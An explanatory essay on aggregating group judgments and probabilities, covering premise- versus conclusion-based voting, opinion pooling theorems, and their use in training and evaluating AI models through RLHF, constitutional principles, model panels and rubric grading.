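This is because averaging amounts to picking one judge at random and adopting all of that judge's opinions. Evidence for P then counts against judge 3, who thought P unlikely but is one of the two judges who think Q likely. Multiplying the averages amounts to picking a judge at random for P and then picking again for Q. So 0.33 makes sense if one judge probably understands the whole case better than the others, and 0.40 makes sense if being right about the act doesn't make a judge more likely to be right about the contract.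 The same assumption largely decided which procedure was more accurate when the judges voted.

Averaging also causes trouble when new evidence arrives, because the result can depend on whether the court averages the judges' opinions before or after taking the evidence into account. Suppose someone proves P beyond doubt. The judges' opinions about Q stay at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, so a court that averages them after the proof gives Q a probability of 0.633. A court that updates its earlier average gets 0.52.

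The main alternative is the *logarithmic* pool, a geometric average. The court can apply it to each premise by multiplying the judges' odds and taking the cube root. The odds for P are 9, 9 and 1/9, which gives pooled odds of 2.08 and a probability of 0.675. Q also gets 0.675, so R gets 0.46. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, notes that this pool preserves the independence of events, while arithmetic averaging does not. It also gives Q a probability of 0.675 whether the court updates before or after pooling.

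Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group must pool its members' beliefs geometrically and average their values if it is to maximise expected utility and also update on evidence as a rational individual would. The proof assumes that the pooling rule is continuous and respects unanimous preferences to a minimal extent. The drawback is that the court's probability for R no longer depends only on the judges' probabilities for R, and can differ from theirs even when they all assign R the same probability.

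### Turning the numbers back into verdicts

The court still has to find the defendant liable or not liable. If it accepts whatever is more likely than not, the averages lead it to accept P and Q but reject R, just as in the original case. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises doesn't help, since the result, 0.40, is also below one half. The same problem can arise for a single judge, who gives each premise a probability of 0.7 but both together only 0.49.

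Raising the threshold can prevent outright contradiction. Since P, Q and not-R can't all be true, their probabilities add up to at most 2, so they can't all exceed 2/3. The quota that keeps a voting court consistent is also 2/3, and it has the same limitation. With any threshold below certainty, two propositions can each just pass while their conjunction fails. For example, if two independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of about 0.98.

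The choice of procedure again affects the decision. Suppose the court may grant a temporary order if liability has a probability of at least 0.35. It will refuse the order if it averages the judges' probabilities of liability, but grant it if it averages their probabilities for each premise and multiplies those averages.

Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, study rules that turn members' probabilities into a group's yes-or-no beliefs. They require a rule to handle all profiles, to accept any proposition that every member is certain is true, and to accept none that every member is certain is false. The group must also believe whatever its beliefs imply. Suppose the rule must also treat all members alike and all propositions alike. Then, on any agenda with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, such as the contract agenda, the only possible rule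 is that the group believes a proposition if and only if every member is certain of it. Under this rule, our court would have no beliefs about the case. If the court also had to settle every question, no rule would meet all the requirements.

A group that requires independence but not neutrality has more ways to pool degrees of belief on the contract agenda. Wang and Kim prove that dropping neutrality adds no options on agendas where a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to its own negation, but the contract agenda isn't one of these. Degrees of belief are therefore useful to a panel that can publish its probabilities, but much less useful to a court.

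### Pooling only the premises

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List 2017) adapts the premise-based procedure to probabilities. Dietrich and List argue that the independence condition makes little sense for a compound such as "the economy will grow or atmospheric CO2 causes global warming", because it stops the group from using its opinions about the parts. They therefore require independence only for premises. If people's opinions about a premise shape their other opinions but not the other way round, those other opinions contain no further information about the premise. They also appeal to Pettit's picture of a group that reasons from premises to conclusions.

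The result depends on which certainties the group has to respect. Dietrich and List prove that if the group must share any certainty that all its members have, including certainties about compounds, then it must use the same formula for both premises in a case like the contract case. Suppose every judge is certain that P and Q are either both true or both false. Each judge then gives P and Q equal probabilities, and the court must do so too. So the court's formulas for P and Q give the same result whenever the judges' numbers for P and Q are the same. Since each formula uses only the numbers for its own premise, the two formulas must be identical.

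This result is awkward for courts, because it means they can't give extra weight on P to a judge who is good with evidence and extra weight on Q to one who knows contract law.

With just two logically independent premises, the shared formula needn't be an average. The court could use the median, the middle of the judges' three figures, which is 0.9 for each premise. Multiplying the two medians gives a probability of 0.81 for liability. But two of the three judges put that probability at 0.09, so the median of the judges' own figures for liability is 0.09. Taking medians is in effect majority voting with numbers, and the two procedures' results still differ almost as much as before.

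With three logically independent premises, the formula has to be a weighted average. Let D be the formula, which turns a list of members' probabilities into the group's probability. Suppose every member is certain that exactly one premise is true. If the lists of probabilities for the first two premises are a and b, the list for the third is 1 − a − b, and the group's probabilities must add up to 1:

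D(a) + D(b) + D(1 − a − b) = 1

Now suppose the members move all the probability of the second premise to the first. The first then has a + b and the second has zero, which the group must also treat as zero, so:

D(a + b) + D(1 − a − b) = 1

Comparing the two lines gives D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b). Weighted averages are the only formulas that have this property, keep results between 0 and 1, and respect unanimous certainty.

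When the demands on the group are weaker, the premises must be more tightly linked to force the group to average. If the group must respect unanimous certainty only about single premises and about one premise implying another, it must average its members' degrees of belief if and only if some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three premises. The climate panel's three claims meet this condition, since nobody can consistently accept the emissions claim and the conditional while rejecting the warming claim. Dietrich and Mongin found that, under similar conditions, dictatorship is the only possible rule for yes-or-no judgments, whereas a weighted average can give every member some influence.

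The average probabilities of the premises don't determine the probability of the conclusion. If P and Q each have a probability of 0.633, the probability of both can be anything from 0.267 to 0.633. Dietrich and List suggest that the group could also estimate how the premises are correlated, perhaps by pooling the members' own estimates. All three judges think the premises are uncorrelated, which gives the conclusion a probability of 0.40.

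Filling the gap in this way can override a unanimous certainty. Suppose each employee in the employee-owned company is certain that two of the three premises are true and the other is false, with a third of the employees rejecting each premise. The average for each premise is 2/3, so multiplying the three gives the case for the sacrifice a probability of 8/27, or about 0.30, even though every employee gives it zero. A company that multiplies can therefore commit to respecting consensus only on the premises. Dietrich and List think this can be reasonable, because a consensus on a compound may be "spurious", meaning that the members agree on it without agreeing on any basis for it.

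### When beliefs and values disagree in opposite directions

The same problem arises when a group separates questions of fact from questions of value. Suppose two people, A and B, must decide whether to carry out a project. They agree that they should go ahead if and only if its probability of success multiplied by its benefit exceeds its cost, which is 1.

| | Probability of success | Benefit | Expected benefit |
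|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 |

A thinks the project will probably succeed but would bring little benefit. B thinks it would be very valuable but will probably fail. Both therefore want to refuse it. But if the group averages the probabilities and the benefits separately, it gets an expected benefit of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and goes ahead.

The 2.5 is the average of four products, one for each pairing of A's or B's probability with A's or B's benefit. A's own probability and benefit give 0.9, as do B's, and B's probability with A's benefit gives 0.1. A's probability with B's benefit gives 8.1, and this product determines the decision even though neither of them believes in that combination.

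A general formula shows when this happens. Let pᵢ and bᵢ be member i's probability and benefit, and let p̄ and b̄ be the group's averages. Write each member's figures as the average plus a deviation, so that pᵢ = p̄ + dᵢ and bᵢ = b̄ + eᵢ. Then:

pᵢbᵢ = p̄b̄ + p̄eᵢ + b̄dᵢ + dᵢeᵢ

When we average this over all the members, the two middle terms vanish, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The average of dᵢeᵢ is the *covariance* of belief and value across the members. So:

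average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

In the example, A's deviations are 0.4 and −4, and B's are −0.4 and 4. The covariance is −1.6, so the formula gives 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9. It also applies to the three judges if we replace benefit with the probability of Q, and gives 0.40 − 0.07 = 0.33.

Averaging expected benefits gives the same figure as averaging beliefs and values separately when the covariance is zero. It is zero if everyone agrees on the probability, if everyone agrees on the benefit, or if the two disagreements are unrelated. A negative covariance, as with A and B, makes separate pooling more favourable to action. Wishful thinking would tend to make the covariance positive, since people who value a project most would also expect it to succeed. Suppose one member assigns a probability of 0.8 and a benefit of 3, and the other assigns 0.2 and 0.5. The average expected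 benefit is 1.25, which is enough to act, but separate pooling gives only 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875.

A group can often rule out a conflict without knowing which belief goes with which value. The absolute value of the covariance is at most the standard deviation of the probabilities times that of the benefits. If the product of the averages differs from the cost by more than this limit, both methods lead to the same decision. For A and B, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 4, so the limit is 1.6. The product of their averages, 2.5, is only 1.5 above the cost, so this test doesn't rule out a conflict, and the group has reason to check which belief goes with which value.

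Separate averaging can override a unanimous refusal, but it can't override a unanimous wish to act. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that p̄b̄ is at least the square of the average of √(pᵢbᵢ). If every member's expected benefit pᵢbᵢ exceeds 1, that average also exceeds 1, and so does p̄b̄. Premise-based majority voting under an "and" rule with two premises also favors acting, since it can accept a conclusion that most members reject but can't reject one that most members accept.

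This assumes that A and B measure benefits in the same unit. That holds if they are estimating a sum of money, but it is harder to justify if they are estimating how much each of them would gain in well-being. Suppose a unit on B's scale is worth only a tenth of a unit on A's. On A's scale, B's benefit is then 0.9 and B's cost is 0.1, so B's own choice stays the same. But the group now refuses, because its average benefit is 0.95, its average cost is 0.55, and 0.5 × 0.95 is less than 0.55. Setting the cost at 1 for both members therefore involves a judgment about how their losses compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow denied that such comparisons have any meaning, while Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in making them and may even have to.

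### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

Economists call the principle that a group shouldn't go against a unanimous preference the *Pareto condition*. Separate averaging violates it in the case of A and B, and one might hope that some better formula would not. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, show that this hope is mostly in vain. They consider groups that maximise expected utility and impose four requirements:

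- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- The group adopts any belief that all its members share.
- The whole procedure satisfies the Pareto condition.

They prove that the only way to combine beliefs that meets these requirements is dictatorship.

The theorem is hard to avoid even with geometric averages. If A and B average their figures this way, their probability of success is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and their benefit is √(1 × 9) = 3. The product is 0.9, which matches their unanimous refusal. But the same method also gives failure a probability of 0.3, so the two probabilities add up to only 0.6. This would not matter if the group never had to consider anything that depended on failure, such as insurance. If the group scales the probabilities to add up to 1, each becomes 0.5. The product is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the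 group again goes ahead.

Letting one person set the beliefs isn't enough either. If the group uses A's probability of 0.9 but still averages the benefits, it gets 4.5 and overrides both members. To avoid overriding them in this example, it would have to take both the probability and the benefit from the same person.

Later work reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Mongin reports that relatively weak Pareto conditions lead to dictatorship when the group must satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) summarises results showing that rules that add up everyone's utility satisfy the Pareto condition only if all the members have the same probabilities. This fits the covariance formula, since a shared probability guarantees a covariance of zero however much the members' values differ.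 The paper also adds a theorem for people whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability and are represented by a set of probabilities instead. Even if everyone has the same set, a version of the Pareto condition conflicts with taking everyone's tastes into account.

### Nehring's theorem

In these results the members disagree about both facts and values. Nehring shows that a conflict with the Pareto condition can also arise when they disagree only about the premises. The safety case was an example under majority voting. Under an "and" rule, a high enough quota prevents the conflict. Nehring's main result is that no such remedy exists for most other connection rules.

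Suppose a committee of three should promote a candidate if she meets at least two of four criteria. One member thinks she meets the first and second, another the first and third, and another the first and fourth. All three would promote her, but only the first criterion gets more than one vote, so a committee that decides each criterion by majority turns her down. The committee could instead count a criterion as met if at least one member thinks it is. But if each member thought she met only one criterion, and each had a different one in mind, the committee would find that she met three and promote her, even though every member would reject her.

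Nehring proves that changing the quotas or giving members unequal votes does not help. As long as the committee decides each criterion separately, every rule other than dictatorship overrides a unanimous verdict on some profile. He assumes that extra support never hurts a criterion and that the committee respects unanimous judgments on each criterion. The same result holds for any connection rule with at least five premises where accepting another premise never turns a yes into a no, and where no single premise is necessary or sufficient for the conclusion. Majority voting never overrides a unanimous verdict when a candidate must meet two of three criteria, but few other connection rules are so simple.

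The same problem arises when people hold probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments. In one of Nehring's examples, two investors would share the profits of a venture equally. The venture succeeds only if two independent events both happen, and it then returns ten times the investment, so investing is worthwhile if the probability of success is above 10 per cent. One investor gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both put the probability of success at 9 per cent and would decline. If they pool their opinions of each event, they get 0.5 for both, put the probability of success at 25 per cent, and invest.

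Geometric averages of the probabilities would also avoid the problem in this example, but Nehring proves that no method works for every venture. Suppose a venture can succeed by any of three routes, each requiring two events, with all six events independent. If each of three advisers favours a different route, giving its two events a probability of 0.9 and the other four 0.1, every adviser puts success at about 0.81. If each adviser instead gives 0.9 to two events from different routes and 0.1 to the rest, and no two advisers pick the same event, every adviser puts success at about 0.18.

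In both situations, each event gets one estimate of 0.9 and two of 0.1. A method that treats the advisers equally and pools their opinions event by event must therefore reach the same decision in both. If the investment is worthwhile above a probability of one half, that decision goes against all three advisers in one of the situations.

### What an overridden unanimity means

One reading of these cases is that separate pooling is defective, because it can make a group do something none of its members wants. The other is that the members' agreement matters less than it seems to. A and B both refuse, but they can't both be right about the probability of success, and they may be rejecting a good project by mistake. Brandl (2020) describes how differences in belief and value can cancel out and produce unanimity among people with incompatible reasons, and cites Mongin's 1997 argument that the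 Pareto condition isn't compelling in such cases.

One way to test the agreement is to ask what would happen if A and B came to share a belief.

| Shared probability of success | A's expected benefit | B's expected benefit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

If B is right about the probability, both would still refuse. If A is right, or if the truth lies halfway between their estimates, B would want to go ahead. The unanimous refusal therefore depends on B's estimate, though it is not simply an error.

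In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler responded by restricting the Pareto condition so that the group has to follow a unanimous preference only if the members agree on how likely each outcome is under the options they are comparing. They prove that the group's values must then be a weighted average of individual values, and its beliefs a weighted average of individual beliefs. A and B both refuse, but because they disagree about the chance of success, the restricted condition doesn't require the group to refuse. With equal weights, the averaging rule leads the group to go ahead.

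Nehring thinks the right reading depends on what the members have at stake. He assumes they know one another's judgments and have nothing left to discuss. Otherwise, a group might have good reason to override its members simply because each had seen only part of the evidence.

Nehring finds the case for respecting unanimity strong for the two investors, who are risking their own money. Telling them to act on the 25 per cent figure means telling each to hold a belief that they have considered and rejected. Some would defend this by arguing that rational people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing, so at least one investor must have made a mistake. Nehring replies that rational people may start from different probabilities, and that even people who are mistaken may have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

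He suggests that such a group can still give reasons for its decisions if it stops deciding each premise separately. It could choose the consistent judgment set whose least supported judgment has the most support. This rule never overrides a unanimous judgment, because any set that contradicted one would contain a judgment with no supporters, whereas every judgment in a member's own set has at least one.

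Like the median rule, this rule lacks independence, so opinions about one premise can affect the group's judgment on another. Suppose two of seven judges accept both premises under an "and" rule, two accept only Q and three accept only P. The rule rejects Q, which has the narrowest majority. If two of the three judges who accepted only P then reject it as well, the rule accepts Q and rejects P, although no judge has changed their mind about Q.

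Nehring takes a different view if the two investors are trustees managing money for a child. Their own preferences no longer count, and their opinions matter only as evidence. Since the two events are independent and neither trustee has separate evidence about the venture as a whole, their unanimous estimate of 9 per cent adds no information to their opinions of each event. Nehring concludes that the trustees may properly invest, though he admits this is somewhat paradoxical, because either of them would properly decline as sole trustee. His explanation, which is close to Pettit's view of groups, is that the trustees form an agent in its own right by taking responsibility together.

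The trustees' decision can also be defended without positing a group mind, but only on a factual assumption. If the two trustees are equally likely to be right about each event, and being right about one event is no sign of being right about the other, the possible probabilities of success are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.25. If one trustee is the better judge of business and is right about both events, the probability is 0.09 whichever trustee that is, and they should decline. Their responsibility for someone else's money doesn't settle which assumption is true.

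The same distinction applies to A and B. If they are officials estimating what a project would be worth to the public, at least one of them is wrong about the benefit as well as the probability, so there is little reason to defer to their joint refusal. If the figures are their private gains, both can be right about the benefit. Neither expects to gain from going ahead, so neither would pay the other to agree to it.

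## AI systems that combine people's reasons or their verdicts

A company that trains an AI model on many people's opinions has to choose whether to ask them for verdicts, such as which of two answers is better, or for something closer to reasons, such as what the model should take into account. The same choice arises when the opinions come from several models instead.

### What training methods collect

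The usual way to train a language model on human judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Someone who prefers a refusal to an answer doesn't have to say why, so RLHF resembles the conclusion-based procedure.

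*Constitutional AI* gives the model a written list of principles and trains it to judge its own answers by them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes the norms as implicit in RLHF's many individual judgments and explicit in Constitutional AI's list. In Collective Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project described in 2024, about 1,000 Americans helped write the list by proposing principles and voting on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the result.

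Such principles only loosely resemble the premises in the contract case. "Refuse if the harm would outweigh the user's interest" is closer to a connection rule. The public in effect writes the legal doctrine, and the model alone decides whether the premises hold for each request.

Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts can supply the comparisons for RLHF and the public can write the principles of a constitution, so either method can be democratic or expert-led. They divide norm-setting into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength, and combining them into an overall verdict. The public could do the first step, for example, while experts add reasons that people missed or veto bad ones. RLHF collects only the overall verdicts, so experts have no list of reasons to correct.

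### One request before a panel

Suppose all 100 members of a panel agree that a model should refuse a request if and only if its answer would materially help someone do harm (P) and that harm would outweigh the user's interest in an answer (Q). For one borderline request, 30 members accept both premises, 35 accept only P, 30 accept only Q and 5 accept neither. P passes with 65 votes and Q with 60, but only 30 members think the model should refuse.

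| What the panel votes on | What the model does | If P proves false | If P proves true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or answer | answers, 70 to 30 | still answers | still answers, until a new vote reverses this by 60 to 40 |
| P and Q | refuses | answers, without a new vote | still refuses, because Q passed |
| Only the general rule | depends on its own view of P and Q | answers, if it learns the evidence | depends on its own view of Q |

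The third column shows what happens if the answer turns out to add nothing to what anyone can read in a library. A developer with votes on the premises can correct P, let the model answer, and keep the vote on Q for the next request that raises the same kind of harm. A developer with only verdicts doesn't need to change anything, but the 30 votes for refusal stay in the training data and may make the model refuse similar requests for a reason that no longer holds. If the developer knows that everyone followed the rule, it can discard those votes, since everyone who voted to refuse must have accepted P.

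The votes for answering are harder to interpret. Suppose someone uses such an answer to do harm, which proves P true. The 30 members who accepted only Q would now vote to refuse, and refusal would win by 60 to 40. But the developer can't tell from the original tally how many of the 70 had rejected P, so it has to ask the panel again.

A model trained only on the general rule needs no new vote in either case, because it can apply the rule to the new evidence. But if it reaches the wrong verdict, the developer has to find out whether it misjudged P or Q, and its written explanation may not accurately describe what produced the verdict.

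With votes on the premises, the developer can also treat facts and values differently. Specialists can test whether an answer would help someone do harm, and their result can replace the panel's vote on P while the vote on Q stands. The drawback is that the premise-based model initially refuses a user whom 70 of the 100 members would have answered. Multiplying the shares of support for P and Q would also overstate support for refusal, giving 0.39 instead of 0.30, because members who support P are less likely than the others to support Q.

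Asking about premises also assumes that people know their own reasons. A panel member may feel that a refusal is wrong and then reject whichever premise is easier to doubt. Her verdict would be sincere, but her votes on P and Q would poorly predict her verdict on another request. Comparisons avoid this problem and take less effort than a questionnaire about every premise.

### Statements that a model writes for the group

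Some newer systems let people answer in their own words. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) compare several of them in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. On Polis, the platform that participants in Collective Constitutional AI used, people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Software groups voters with similar voting records and looks for statements with support across the groups. Revel and Pénigaud use the term *bridging hypothesis* for the assumption that such statements represent everyone. By this standard, a statement supported by 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans beats one supported by 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans, even though the first has less support overall if the parties are equally large.

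In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, participants write their opinions and a language model drafts possible consensus statements. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method uses these predictions to select the top four. The participants then rank those four themselves and comment on the winner, and the machine repeats the process with their comments.

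Here people vote on whole draft statements, which can contain both a verdict and reasons for it. If every draft is consistent, so is the winner, but it may give a reason that most members reject. Suppose the refusal panel votes on four drafts, one for each consistent set of opinions, and each member ranks the drafts by how many of their claims about P, Q and refusal she disagrees with, fewest first. The draft "the answer would help someone do harm, but the user's interest matters more, so the model should answer" beats each of the others head to head, so the Schulze method selects it, even though 60 of the 100 members think the harm would outweigh the user's interest.

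A drafting model could avoid this by leaving out the reasons. "The model should answer" has 70 supporters, and Sunstein might welcome it as an incompletely theorized agreement, but readers may think the agreement is deeper than it is. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) suggests that such statements may win approval because they are vague enough to obscure disagreement. It also objects that when a language model interprets people's opinions and writes the consensus, nobody can check or reliably reproduce the aggregation, whereas they could with an explicit voting rule. The Schulze method is explicit, but models produce the drafts and predicted rankings it uses.

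Revel and Pénigaud cite List and Pettit among the philosophers who have studied how groups form judgments. The refusal panel example applies that work to an imaginary vote, so it isn't evidence of how often real consensus statements have this defect.

Reasons can also disappear before anyone votes on them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. The researchers scored the summaries with a model trained on 3,600 human evaluations. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with at most 0.4 for general-purpose models, so the finding depends on a rough measure. If the effect is real, it matters more for premises than for verdicts, since a group can't vote on an objection that the summary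 omits.

### Panels of models

The members of the group can also be models. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) includes combining several AI agents' inputs as an example of a judgment aggregation problem. Another of its examples resembles the interest-rate committee, whose medians didn't add up. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must equal the product of the first two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the median estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, and the product of the first two is only 2,756 billion. Averages don't satisfy this equation either. A developer who combined three forecasting agents' estimates separately for each variable would have the same problem.

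The accuracy results for large courts depended on members making independent mistakes, and models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

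effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes was right about 94 per cent of the time. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the nine-model panel. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

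The established methods of combining votes that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, even with access to the correct labels. The comparison with the best single model is somewhat unfair to the panel, because different models were best on different sets of items and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings, since a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most.

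Kohli's judges answered one question at a time, so the experiment doesn't compare votes on premises with votes on a conclusion and is only indirectly relevant. If models share mistakes about the premises to the same extent as in the experiment, a panel of nine is closer to the court whose judges all follow one expert than to the court of independent judges. Voting on premises then has a smaller advantage, and a unanimous finding deserves less trust.

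Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, report a more encouraging result for models that talk to one another. They put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in groups of three and asked each group to agree on an answer. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs, the average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.164 for a group's consensus and 0.195 for the mean of its three initial estimates. Consensus also did better than averaging when the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with accuracy measured against the human reviewers' decisions, and when they forecast 44 results in the 2026 football World Cup.

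Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, which fits Kohli's finding that shared errors are the main problem. Models that received only the others' estimates of the disks improved, but less than those that exchanged messages. This suggests that something besides the verdicts was useful, but it is weak evidence for exchanging reasons because the messages averaged only seven words.

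Another approach compares the models' reasoning directly. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes merging duplicate lines of reasoning and then examining where the remaining lines diverge. If six models reach a wrong answer through the same faulty step, their agreement counts for less than it would in a vote. The method assumes that each question has only one correct answer, so it suits P better than Q.

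### Pooling models' moral scores

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pool numerical moral ratings instead of votes. They asked language models to rate the conduct in 42,501 everyday dilemmas from an online forum, scoring its acceptability from 0 to 1 by each of five standards: justice, virtue, duty, utility and common sense. The pooling method alternates between two steps.

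1. Given an estimate of each model's reliability, calculate the probability that the conduct is acceptable by a given standard.
2. Given those probabilities, re-estimate each model's reliability. A model counts as reliable if its scores are consistently near 1 where the group finds conduct acceptable and near 0 where it doesn't.

The steps repeat until the numbers stabilize. If a model differs sharply from the consensus on a particular standard, the method then retrains how that model represents the words for that standard.

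This resembles premise-based pooling because each moral standard gets its own collective score, but no connection rule turns the five scores into a decision. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than moral truth, so "reliability" means agreement with the other models. The calculation also treats the models' errors as independent. If one model's score makes "acceptable" three times as likely as "unacceptable", three copies of that model would make it 27 times as likely without adding any information. Four of the eight models in the experiment belonged to the Llama family, so a shared bias could shape the consensus and raise the apparent reliability of the models that have it.

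### Do the verdicts follow from the reasons?

Political scientists developed the *Deliberative Reason Index* to test whether people in a discussion connect their reasons to their conclusions in similar ways. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate, and takes the absolute difference. The index is:

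1 − 2 × (average difference over all pairs)

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2, the difference is 0.6 and the index for that pair is −0.2. If both correlations are 0.2, the pair scores a perfect 1, even though they disagree a great deal. People who disagree can therefore score high if their disagreement has a visible basis. A pair like Judges 2 and 3 in the contract case, who agree on the verdict but disagree about both premises, lowers the index.

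*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) applies the index to language models on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Groups of five agents answered the survey, discussed the topic for two rounds and answered again. In a control condition, the groups skipped the discussion. The study ran each topic five times with each of 11 model combinations in each of three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs.

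The models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of respect, justification and engagement, close to the 2.98 that people scored in an earlier European experiment. But even when the instructions explained the norms of good deliberation, the index rose by only about 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. It rose most on a concrete question about a bridge and fell on more contested topics such as healthcare reform and begging.

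The models also disagreed less than people did before discussion. The average distance between their survey answers was about a third of the human average, and it grew slightly during discussion, whereas people's answers moved closer together. Mixing models from different companies raised the initial distance to only about half the human average.

In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents contrasting personas based on real participants' considerations. This made their initial answers more diverse than people's, but the index still didn't improve.

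| Change in agreement after discussion | Models with personas | People, same topics |
|---|---|---|
| On considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| On preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |

Flechtner concludes that people revise their preferences to fit shared considerations, while models tend to revise their considerations to fit their preferences. In the contract case, the models would keep the verdict and change a premise. A simpler explanation also fits the figures. The personas were defined by their considerations, so the agents may have drifted back towards the models' usual views on those considerations. Either way, a developer who replaced a human panel with such agents couldn't assume that the agents' final verdicts followed from the reasons they had discussed.

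Flechtner's index measures how reasons relate to verdicts across pairs of members, whereas the discursive dilemma concerns majorities. A group can score well on the index and still have inconsistent majorities, so the index can supplement a check for the dilemma but not replace it.

### Grading answers item by item

Developers often have models grade other models' work against a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should do. The grading model can either assess each item separately, leaving a formula to combine the results, or give a single overall verdict. This is close to the choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion, with the formula as the connection rule.

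*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports how often AI judges agreed with people on overall verdicts and on individual rubric items. When three model judges chose between two answers overall, their majority agreed with the human majority 69.2 per cent of the time. On individual rubric items, the models agreed with people 89 to 98 per cent of the time when people saw a violation, but only 22 to 49 per cent of the time when people thought the answer satisfied the item.

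The effect of this strictness depends on the formula. If an answer must satisfy all five items on a list, even a judge that recognised each satisfied item 49 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass a fully satisfactory answer less than 3 per cent of the time. If the formula instead counts the satisfied items, the same strictness lowers most scores, but the better of two answers may still score higher. A developer who sees the item scores can find and correct this bias, which would be much harder with only an overall verdict.

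The usual argument for grading criteria separately is the *halo effect*, where a good impression of one quality raises the grade for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore uses separate judgments as its main method and compares them with judgments made after reading the whole rubric at once. The judge gives one verdict per item in both conditions, so this doesn't compare premises with conclusions. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites experiments on essay scoring and instruction following in which grading each criterion separately tended to bring models closer to human graders, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away, which suggests that splitting a verdict into parts helps only up to a point.

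*Agreement Without Alignment* also warns that clearer rubrics can make model judges agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. Consensus among the judges on each item is therefore a poor substitute for having people check some of the items.

### Who controls the premises

Whoever writes a rubric or a questionnaire chooses the premises, and that choice can decide the verdict. A vote on verdicts takes this power away from the designer, which is one of the best reasons for asking people to compare answers. The designer still makes other choices, such as who is on the panel and which answers they compare.

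Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that polling people can't replace moral reasoning about how considerations combine and only makes that reasoning less visible. Their example is a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it protects children but suppresses a historical record. Leaving it up preserves the record and public access but raises concerns about dignity. If the system counts favourable considerations, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If any unfavourable consideration is a veto, neither option is permissible. People could therefore agree on every premise and still need to choose a rule for getting from the premises to a verdict. Polling them on whether to remove the photograph would avoid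 that choice for this case only.

Baum and Slavkovik also describe how a system could handle uncertainty about facts and values together. It would evaluate each option under every pairing of a possible situation and a moral view, and weight each result by the probability of that pairing. Unlike separate averages, these weights can preserve which beliefs go with which values, but someone still has to choose them.

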